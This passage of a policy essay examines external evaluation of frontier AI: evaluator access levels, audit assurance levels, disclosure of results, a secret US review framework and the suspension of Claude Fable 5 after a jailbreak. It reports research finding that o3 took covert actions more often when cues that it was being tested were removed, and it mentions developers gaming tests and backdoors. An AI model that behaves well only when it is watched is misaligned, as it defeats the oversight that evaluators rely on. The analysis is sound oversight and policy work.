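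Even a little grey-box access can save a lot of testing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The chance that it writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. If a dangerous answer is five tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Evaluators who could only ask questions would need about 100,000 attempts on average to see that answer once, but if they could read the probabilities, they could calculate the chance directly. The calculation covers only one exact wording at a time, and a model can phrase a dangerous answer in many ways, so evaluators still need ordinary sampling.

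Deep access to one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An audit might find the flagship model well controlled while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter the day after the audit ends. A company with a secure public service might store its models' weights carelessly, and a thief who copied them could run the models without filters.

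### How long evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues also propose a scale for review time, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They found no company that appeared to have given evaluators that long. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

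Some evaluators have since had more time. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half of what the Code suggests. It also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but it was studying the pace of the company's research, not testing one model before release.

In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Brundage and colleagues list problems that use up the time, such as tight limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and changes to the model that invalidate earlier results.

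Deeper access can partly make up for a short review, because reading the model's output probabilities gives a precise estimate from fewer samples. But a week is too short to make much use of thousands of pages of documents. Detecting some dangers also requires a particular kind of access, however much time or information the evaluators have. For example, evaluators limited to prompts would struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, even if they had the full training data.

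Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by depth of access, amount of information and time. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a large jump in ability. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. The first two levels call for at least 20 business days and the third for more, so the review of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short for even the lowest level.

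Developers have some good reasons to keep reviews short. A longer review needs more staff to support it and may delay a launch. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the evaluators test the wrong version. A developer could reduce this last problem by letting evaluators start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

### Four levels of assurance

The access levels describe what evaluators receive for one test. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit of a developer justifies. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

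| Level | What auditors get | What they might conclude | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Most of what the company tells them, including that its documents match its practice |
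| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; grey-box access; incident records; interviews across the company | They reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release rule for this model | The parts they sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
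| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, and a determined liar could probably fool them. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they try to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

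They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing. The bigger obstacles are a shortage of skilled auditors and developers' reluctance to share secrets.

#### Where practice stands

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One of the first AAL-1 audits, in their view, was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work.

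METR's later stay at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, staff interviews and use of internal data. It focused on how fast AI was speeding up research and was probably close to AAL-2 on that question, but a full AAL-2 audit would also rerun a sample of the company's safety tests and examine its safeguards. Transluce plans to spend six weeks at OpenAI, which is closer to AAL-1 in length, although it will also see records of earlier runs.

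Legal duties could make audits more common without making them more thorough. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits. Auditors could do much of the work for these audits from documents and interviews, without looking inside a model.

#### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 must show that the company has not hidden anything important, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

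Computing records can at least limit how much a company could hide. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, or 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If its records account for 95% of those chip-days, the missing 450,000 could hide a run that used 5,000 chips for the whole period. Accounting for 99% would cut that to 1,000 chips. This works only if the records are honest and the auditors know about every chip, which is why AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident logs and physical inspections.

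Auditors would also have to keep watching, because a finding can go out of date within days, and do so without exposing the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the data behind it, might eventually help, but for now they need too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. Simpler measures, such as embedded auditors and rewards for employees who report hidden training runs, could come earlier.

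### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

Apollo Research wants access to models' internals mainly because some models recognise when they are being tested. Its paper with AVERI, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), argues that evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot tell whether it is behaving well just for the test.

Apollo's evidence includes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. When they removed remarks suggesting that the situation was a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that recognising a test made o3 behave better. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access could not have run the experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

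Reasoning traces also miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this recognition in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview using probes, small classifiers trained to spot a particular pattern inside a model. The probes found signs of recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model openly mentioned being tested in only 0.8%.

Apollo therefore asks for access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Some developers can turn down a model's internal signals that it is being tested, to see whether it then behaves worse. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its general rule is parity, under which outside evaluators get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show the outsiders don't need it or that something else works as well.

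The parity rule is the most persuasive part of the case. If a developer needed to look inside its model to be confident that it was safe, we can hardly expect outsiders to be as confident without looking. The rule also adjusts as methods improve, because a developer that finds a better test has to share it.

There is less evidence that outsiders would learn much from internals today. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence that it finds hidden behaviour came mostly from openly available models. Probes also make mistakes, so evaluators would need to know their error rates. If a probe wrongly reported recognition in 5% of runs, most of a 6.5% rate would be false positives. These are reasons to give evaluators access and test the methods, but also to treat their first findings with caution.

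Apollo Research also wants access earlier in development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. An internal model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring. Apollo would gain work if developers agreed, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

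### Can developers share access safely?

Developers worry about theft and misuse. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over evaluators' publications because of concerns about trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets has some technical basis. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

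Many of these risks have known remedies. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, notes that developers can reduce the risk by giving access through an API, a controlled connection to the model. Evaluators can then study activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can protect documents with supervised reading rooms, expiring accounts and logs of who opened what. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaking them cover some of what evaluators remember.

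Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on these questions. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the test can run without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

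Vetting evaluators once would also be easier than negotiating trust again for every model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities certify or accredit evaluators.

Security is a strong reason not to hand over a copy of the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. It is a much weaker reason to refuse supervised tests on the developer's own servers. Charnock and colleagues think their second access level is already feasible for developers. Trade secrets don't explain a one-week review either, since an evaluator with the same access for four weeks sees few additional secrets. A longer review mainly takes more staff time and delays the launch.

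### Access is not proof

People may be reassured simply because a developer has given outsiders access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against this in its title, and considers how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised such access to their operations.

Access can achieve little on its own, as the case of the energy company Enron shows. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could examine its private accounts but still failed to stop one of the best-known corporate frauds. Brundage and colleagues blame the auditor's incentives, since Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for the audit. They add that audits in general have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

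AI evaluators also often lack a clear claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies seldom make structured, falsifiable claims about safety, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Unlike an accountant, who knows what a false balance sheet looks like, an evaluator with access to every weight and document may still not know what would count as proof that a model is under control.

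*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), suggests asking exactly what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company, and gives an evaluator a month with its monitoring system. The system shows only the agents it monitors, so even a year of access would not reveal one it missed. The evaluator needs a separate list of agents, perhaps from the computing records, to check against the monitored ones. That check could prove the claim false, so it is much better evidence than a longer look at the monitoring system.

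If a developer withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against the company, as financial auditors do. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a conclusion about a model with no internet access should expire when the developer connects it to the internet.

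## What must be made public?

A finding can influence customers, legislators and other researchers only if somebody publishes it. Even an evaluator with excellent access does little for them if the published report leaves out what they need to judge the finding.

### The five parts of a full account

A complete account of an evaluation has five parts, and developers or governments can publish some without the others:

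| Part | In a test of hacking ability | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The level of ability that triggers safeguards or a delay | Whether the bar is in a sensible place, and whether anyone moved it |
| Method | The tasks, tools, number of attempts and grading rules | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether a repeat gives the same answer |
| Results | The scores, with margins of error and failed runs | How the model compares with the criteria and with other models |
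| Terms | Who chose and paid the evaluator, what they saw, and who could edit the report | How much weight to give a favourable finding |
| Decision | Release, restriction or delay, and who decided | Whether the test changed anything |

Suppose a developer announces that its model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer doesn't publish its method, readers can't tell whether the model had one attempt at each task or ten, or whether the tasks would challenge a professional or only a student. Readers also need the criteria to know whether the developer had promised to act at 20% or at 50%. Without this information, they can't judge whether the result is alarming or reassuring and have to rely on the developer's interpretation.

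Publishing only the decision causes a similar problem. "We delayed the release after testing" sounds responsible, but readers can't tell from it whether the tests found a serious danger or an ordinary software fault.

### The US voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mostly with defending American computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Its third section gave government agencies 60 days to set up two things (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

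One was a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

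The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If those partners then have the model for two weeks before the public does, the government's access could begin 44 days before the public launch.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, so the White House chose to withhold it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the reason was national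 security, a wish to avoid outside advice, or something else.

Much of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meeting, whose accounts appeared in Axios' *Scoop*. By early December, the public record looked like this:

| Part | What outsiders know about the framework |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A covered model is closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but the last two terms have no clear definition; the threshold is classified |
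| Method | The benchmark is classified; officials from several parts of the administration take part in reviews |
| Results | Nothing |
| Terms | Up to 30 days' access in a high-security environment, with logs of who uses the model; no official list of participating companies or trusted partners |
| Decision | No official list of the models reviewed or of what happened to them |

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is odd from a safety standpoint, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. A review before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, which its developer can withdraw. The exclusion does less damage to public knowledge, since outsiders can test an open model themselves.

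#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, without oversight from Congress or the public.

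The US government produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

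Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. One of the 30 records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that discusses the legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling developers which trusted partners the government had cleared. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished writing the framework.

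The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that its lists of partners come from developers' confidential customer lists. To withhold the framework, it also relies on an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. That exemption is harder to justify if the 31 July text is the one that officials discussed with Nvidia and Meta four days later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

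### Did CAISI stop publishing?

NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was testing models before the order. In May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed a description of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website that month without explanation.

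In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report, which names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

The report is probably right in substance, but officials have not been completely silent. On 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave results for a Chinese model, including how it compared with other models at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese, because its weights were open, or because the British institute was a partner in the work. By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation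 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

NIST still publishes guidance on testing methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI). The centre is therefore telling others how to test models while keeping most of its own findings private. Good guidance may improve tests elsewhere, but a hospital or a bank cannot learn from it whether a particular model is safe to use.

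Politicians from both parties have objected. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. He argued in his letter that open findings help the people who build models and tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

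In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna pointed to a narrower gap, writing that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study both and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna could still quote the July assessment of Kimi K3, whose "safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Without that assessment, he would have had much less to ask the Commerce Secretary about.

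### The best case for secrecy

Some details are dangerous to publish. A realistic hacking test may contain unfixed software flaws that publication would reveal to attackers. Even without the test itself, a finding that one model is unusually good at attacking power stations could show criminals which model to jailbreak and spies which weights to steal. A precise threshold might also reveal which attacks the NSA finds hardest to stop.

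Developers can also game a test they know. If a high score triggers a government review, a developer that wants to avoid the review could train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving closely related skills intact, or stop improving the model's performance on those tasks just below the threshold. A classified test makes both harder.

Trade secrets matter more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because developers can refuse to take part. If taking part exposed their customers' names or gave rivals useful information, fewer would submit their models. We can add this to the earlier formula by letting *c* be the share of dangerous models that developers submit:

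share of expected harm removed = *c* × *s* × *a*

Suppose the test catches 60% of the dangerous models submitted to it. In an open scheme, developers submit 40% of their dangerous models, and public pressure means that 70% of flags lead to an effective response. The scheme removes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17%, of the harm. In a secret scheme, developers submit 90%, but only 40% of flags lead to an effective response, which removes about 22%. On these invented figures, the secret scheme is better unless its response rate falls below about 31%.

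Nobody outside government can estimate the real figures, partly because of the secrecy. The case for secrecy strongly supports hiding test questions, attack methods and customers' names, but the White House has withheld much more than that. The case gives little reason to hide how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took or how they ended. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

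The risk of gaming is a particularly weak reason to keep the framework secret, because officials have already shown the rules to the participating developers, who are best placed to game them. Hiding the test questions from those developers makes sense, but officials can do that and still publish the seven pages that explain how the scheme works.

Secrecy also lets a developer benefit from a review that nobody can assess. De Mooy expects companies to be able to advertise that their models completed the 30-day review. Google has already said it gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A customer who hears such a claim doesn't know what the government tested, what would have counted as failure, or whether officials asked for changes. The claim rests on what the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls "institutional faith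 rather than verifiable evidence".

### Publishing part of the record

#### Public criteria and private questions

American export controls have long combined public rules with secret methods. The government published the encryption strength, in bits, at which its controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules covered them without learning what encryption the government could break.

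De Mooy suggests something similar for AI, with a public list of the abilities that trigger a review. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to see it. A simpler trigger is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, while an earlier American threshold was 10²⁶. Developers can measure computing in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. For example, a better training method might cut the computing a model needs from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to about 0.7 × 10²⁶, so that it falls below the American threshold with the same abilities. De Mooy would therefore use a computing threshold only to select models for proper testing.

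The test questions can stay private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. When questions are private, outsiders must trust that the testers did not change them between models, but a cryptographic hash can reduce the need for that trust. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. Testers could publish the hash before they begin and the questions after retiring them, so that anyone could check that the two match. A match would prove only that the questions stayed the same, not that they were good.

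#### Public summaries and full reports for regulators

An evaluator can give a regulator or a legislative committee the full report and give everyone else a summary. De Mooy's minimum for the US framework is yearly statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, an unclassified summary for Congress, and prompt notice to the public whenever a review leads to a restriction. De Mooy also wants consequences for missed reports, such as a duty to notify an inspector general and, if the lapses continue, an expiry date that sends the scheme back to Congress.

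A summary can be accurate and still mislead, as with Anthropic's public claim of a speed-up below "a factor of 2". Somebody who has read the full report should therefore publicly confirm that the summary is fair. That requires time and expertise, which may be hard to find in government. CAISSI, for example, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

#### Redactions that expire

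Many secrets lose their value with time. The details of a jailbreak are dangerous until the developer fixes it, and a training method stops being a secret once competitors discover it. An evaluator could attach a reason and an expiry date to every redaction, after which the text becomes public unless the developer makes a new case for hiding it. For example, a flaw might stay secret until 90 days after the fix, and a business secret for a year.

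Expiry dates on redactions require whoever wants continued secrecy to justify it, and they let readers eventually learn whether a redaction protected the public or only the company's reputation. They do not suit information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Even when a redaction will expire, the public needs the outcome and the main reasons at the time of the release decision.

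### Standard evaluation reports

A common reporting format makes omissions easier to notice, because a missing item shows up as a blank. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared 15 earlier formats and tools, from general descriptions of models to logs of individual test runs, and found none that combined the whole record. They also reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or use evaluations, and built a public system that collects results and shows what each report lacks.

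Their format covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. It also requires each score to be reported with the metric, the evaluator and the exact test used. The claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for instance, refers to the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis measured on the advanced section of MATH-500, one of a family of related tests. Somebody else could use a different section or scoring rule, get a different number and also call it a MATH score.

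Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The gaps were large:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could somebody repeat the test? | 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic detail, such as the prompt format or a setting that controls randomness |
| Do developers report these details? | Where a developer and a third party reported the same test, developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields and third parties 16.6% |
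| How complete is the documentation? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information |
| Has anybody else checked? | A single party reported the result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
| Do reports agree when several exist? | In 51.9% of these groups, results differed by more than the 5% threshold |

Some blanks may mean only that the software or a volunteer missed a detail the developer had published elsewhere. Many of the disagreements could also come from different settings rather than mistakes, but readers usually can't check because most reports omit the settings. The last two rows are worrying together because almost all results come from one source, and when there is more than one, the sources often disagree.

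If buyers or regulators required such a format, developers would mainly have to disclose the test method and some of the terms, including whether they ran the test themselves. They would have to disclose much less about criteria and decisions. A developer could fill in every field and report a dangerous result without disclosing that it released the model anyway, so a format for safety tests also needs fields for the threshold that applied and what the developer did about the result.

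The format does not currently force any disclosure. Reuel and colleagues deliberately allowed a card to be valid even with many blanks, because earlier forms that asked evaluators to fill in everything by hand saw little use. This is a sensible way to encourage adoption, but blanks will put pressure on developers only if readers treat them as a reason to trust a result less. A card also cannot reveal a test whose results nobody published.

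### Promising to publish before the results are known

A developer that chooses what to publish after seeing the results can mislead people using only true statements. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test passes 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A developer names three such tests in advance, and its model passes all three. If the tests err independently, a dangerous model would pass all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and a safe one 72.9% of the time (0.9³). The chance that the model is dangerous therefore falls from 10% to about 1%.

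Another developer runs ten such tests, publishes three passes and does not mention the other seven results. A safe model would almost always pass at least three of the ten, but a dangerous one would also do so about 83% of the time, so the chance that this model is dangerous falls only to about 8.5%. Because both developers published three genuine passes, a reader who sees only the reports cannot tell the two cases apart.

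Readers can tell genuine evaluation from compliance paperwork if developers publicly register the list of tests and a publication date before testing starts. If a developer registers ten tests and publishes seven results, everyone can see that three are missing and ask why. Preregistering the method alone does not oblige evaluators to publish an unwelcome score. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before testing to separate preregistration systems, so a reporting format needs such a register alongside it.

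A promise to publish everything might make a developer reluctant to run tests that could embarrass it. Someone outside the company should therefore set a minimum list of tests whose results must be published. Developers should be free to run others privately, as long as they label them exploratory and don't advertise only selected results. The promise also needs an exception for dangerous details. In those cases, a developer could keep its promise by reporting on the agreed date that the test took place, whether the model crossed the threshold, and why the rest must stay secret.

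The White House could make the same promise without declassifying any test questions. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. If officials committed now to publishing the outcome of every model review and how many days it took, outsiders would learn about the reviews that went badly as well as the ones companies choose to mention.

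## Who can challenge a result?

Publishing a result lets people spot possible errors, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the result. A developer may contest an adverse finding, such as a report that its safeguards failed, because it thinks the finding is mistaken or exaggerated. An outsider, such as an independent researcher, may contest a favourable finding because they have evidence of a danger the tests missed.

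A framework that lets only developers challenge results will correct some false alarms, but it won't correct any case where a dangerous model passed. Outsiders can expose those models. Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous models and outside researchers later expose a quarter of the ones it missed. Together they catch 70% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), although the researchers find theirs after release, when the models may already have done some harm.

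Developers are also much better placed than outsiders to object. They know the model, employ lawyers and usually see a finding first, whereas an outsider may not know a test took place.

### What a fair procedure needs

Whoever made the finding has to give reasons, because nobody can rebut a conclusion without knowing its basis. The challenger also needs access to the evidence. If the evidence is secret, an expert with security clearance can examine it on the challenger's behalf, as some courts already allow. The reviewer should be somebody who did not make the first decision and so has no stake in defending it. A deadline stops either side from winning just by waiting. Publishing the outcome lets other developers and researchers know what to expect and see over time whether the reviewer ever rules against the powerful side.

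### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The biggest dispute so far over an adverse finding began in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

#### The finding

On Thursday, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

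The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove the safeguards, as reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government therefore had a technical opinion before it acted, but it has not published that opinion.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides' conflicting accounts of the next few hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). According to the source, the first call contained no details,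 only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes. A dated, written request would have settled the question, but neither side has published one.

#### The order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

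The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic was therefore arguing with officials about a concern that was not in the written order.

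#### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the government had so far given the company only verbal evidence.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That is a strong reply if it is right, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

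Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter from security experts arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter eventually drew more than 100 signatures. However, Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and it is unclear how many of the signatories had seen it.

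*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the finding far more gravely, as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had, and it later drafted a severity scale that rates findings the same way. Officials asked what an attacker could get from an exceptionally capable model if its safeguards failed. Even a harmless breach can be a warning, because a technique that unlocks one blocked task may unlock others.

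Anthropic says the technique could not unlock anything that only a model of Mythos's ability could do. This was the most important point to verify. An independent tester could probably have checked it within days by trying the technique on harder tasks, but nobody has published such a test.

#### The case for acting first

Officials did not need to be certain to justify a short suspension. Let *H* be the harm per day of leaving a dangerous model available, and *C* the cost per day of switching off a safe one. If officials thought there was a 5% chance that the finding was as serious as they feared, suspension was worthwhile when

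0.05 × *H* > 0.95 × *C*

so *H* had to be more than 19 times *C*. For a model that might help somebody attack banks or power grids, a reasonable official could believe that. A long notice period would also have given attackers time to use the jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already done so, but the evidence for this is not public, and Anthropic said that officials never raised it.

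Some critics of the order accept part of this case. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the public record gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is hostile to the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

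The argument justifies making the first decision quickly, but it also means reviewing that decision quickly, because the 5% estimate should change as evidence arrives. If tests on weaker models had lowered it to 1%, keeping the model off would have been justified only if *H* were at least 99 times *C*.

#### The restoration

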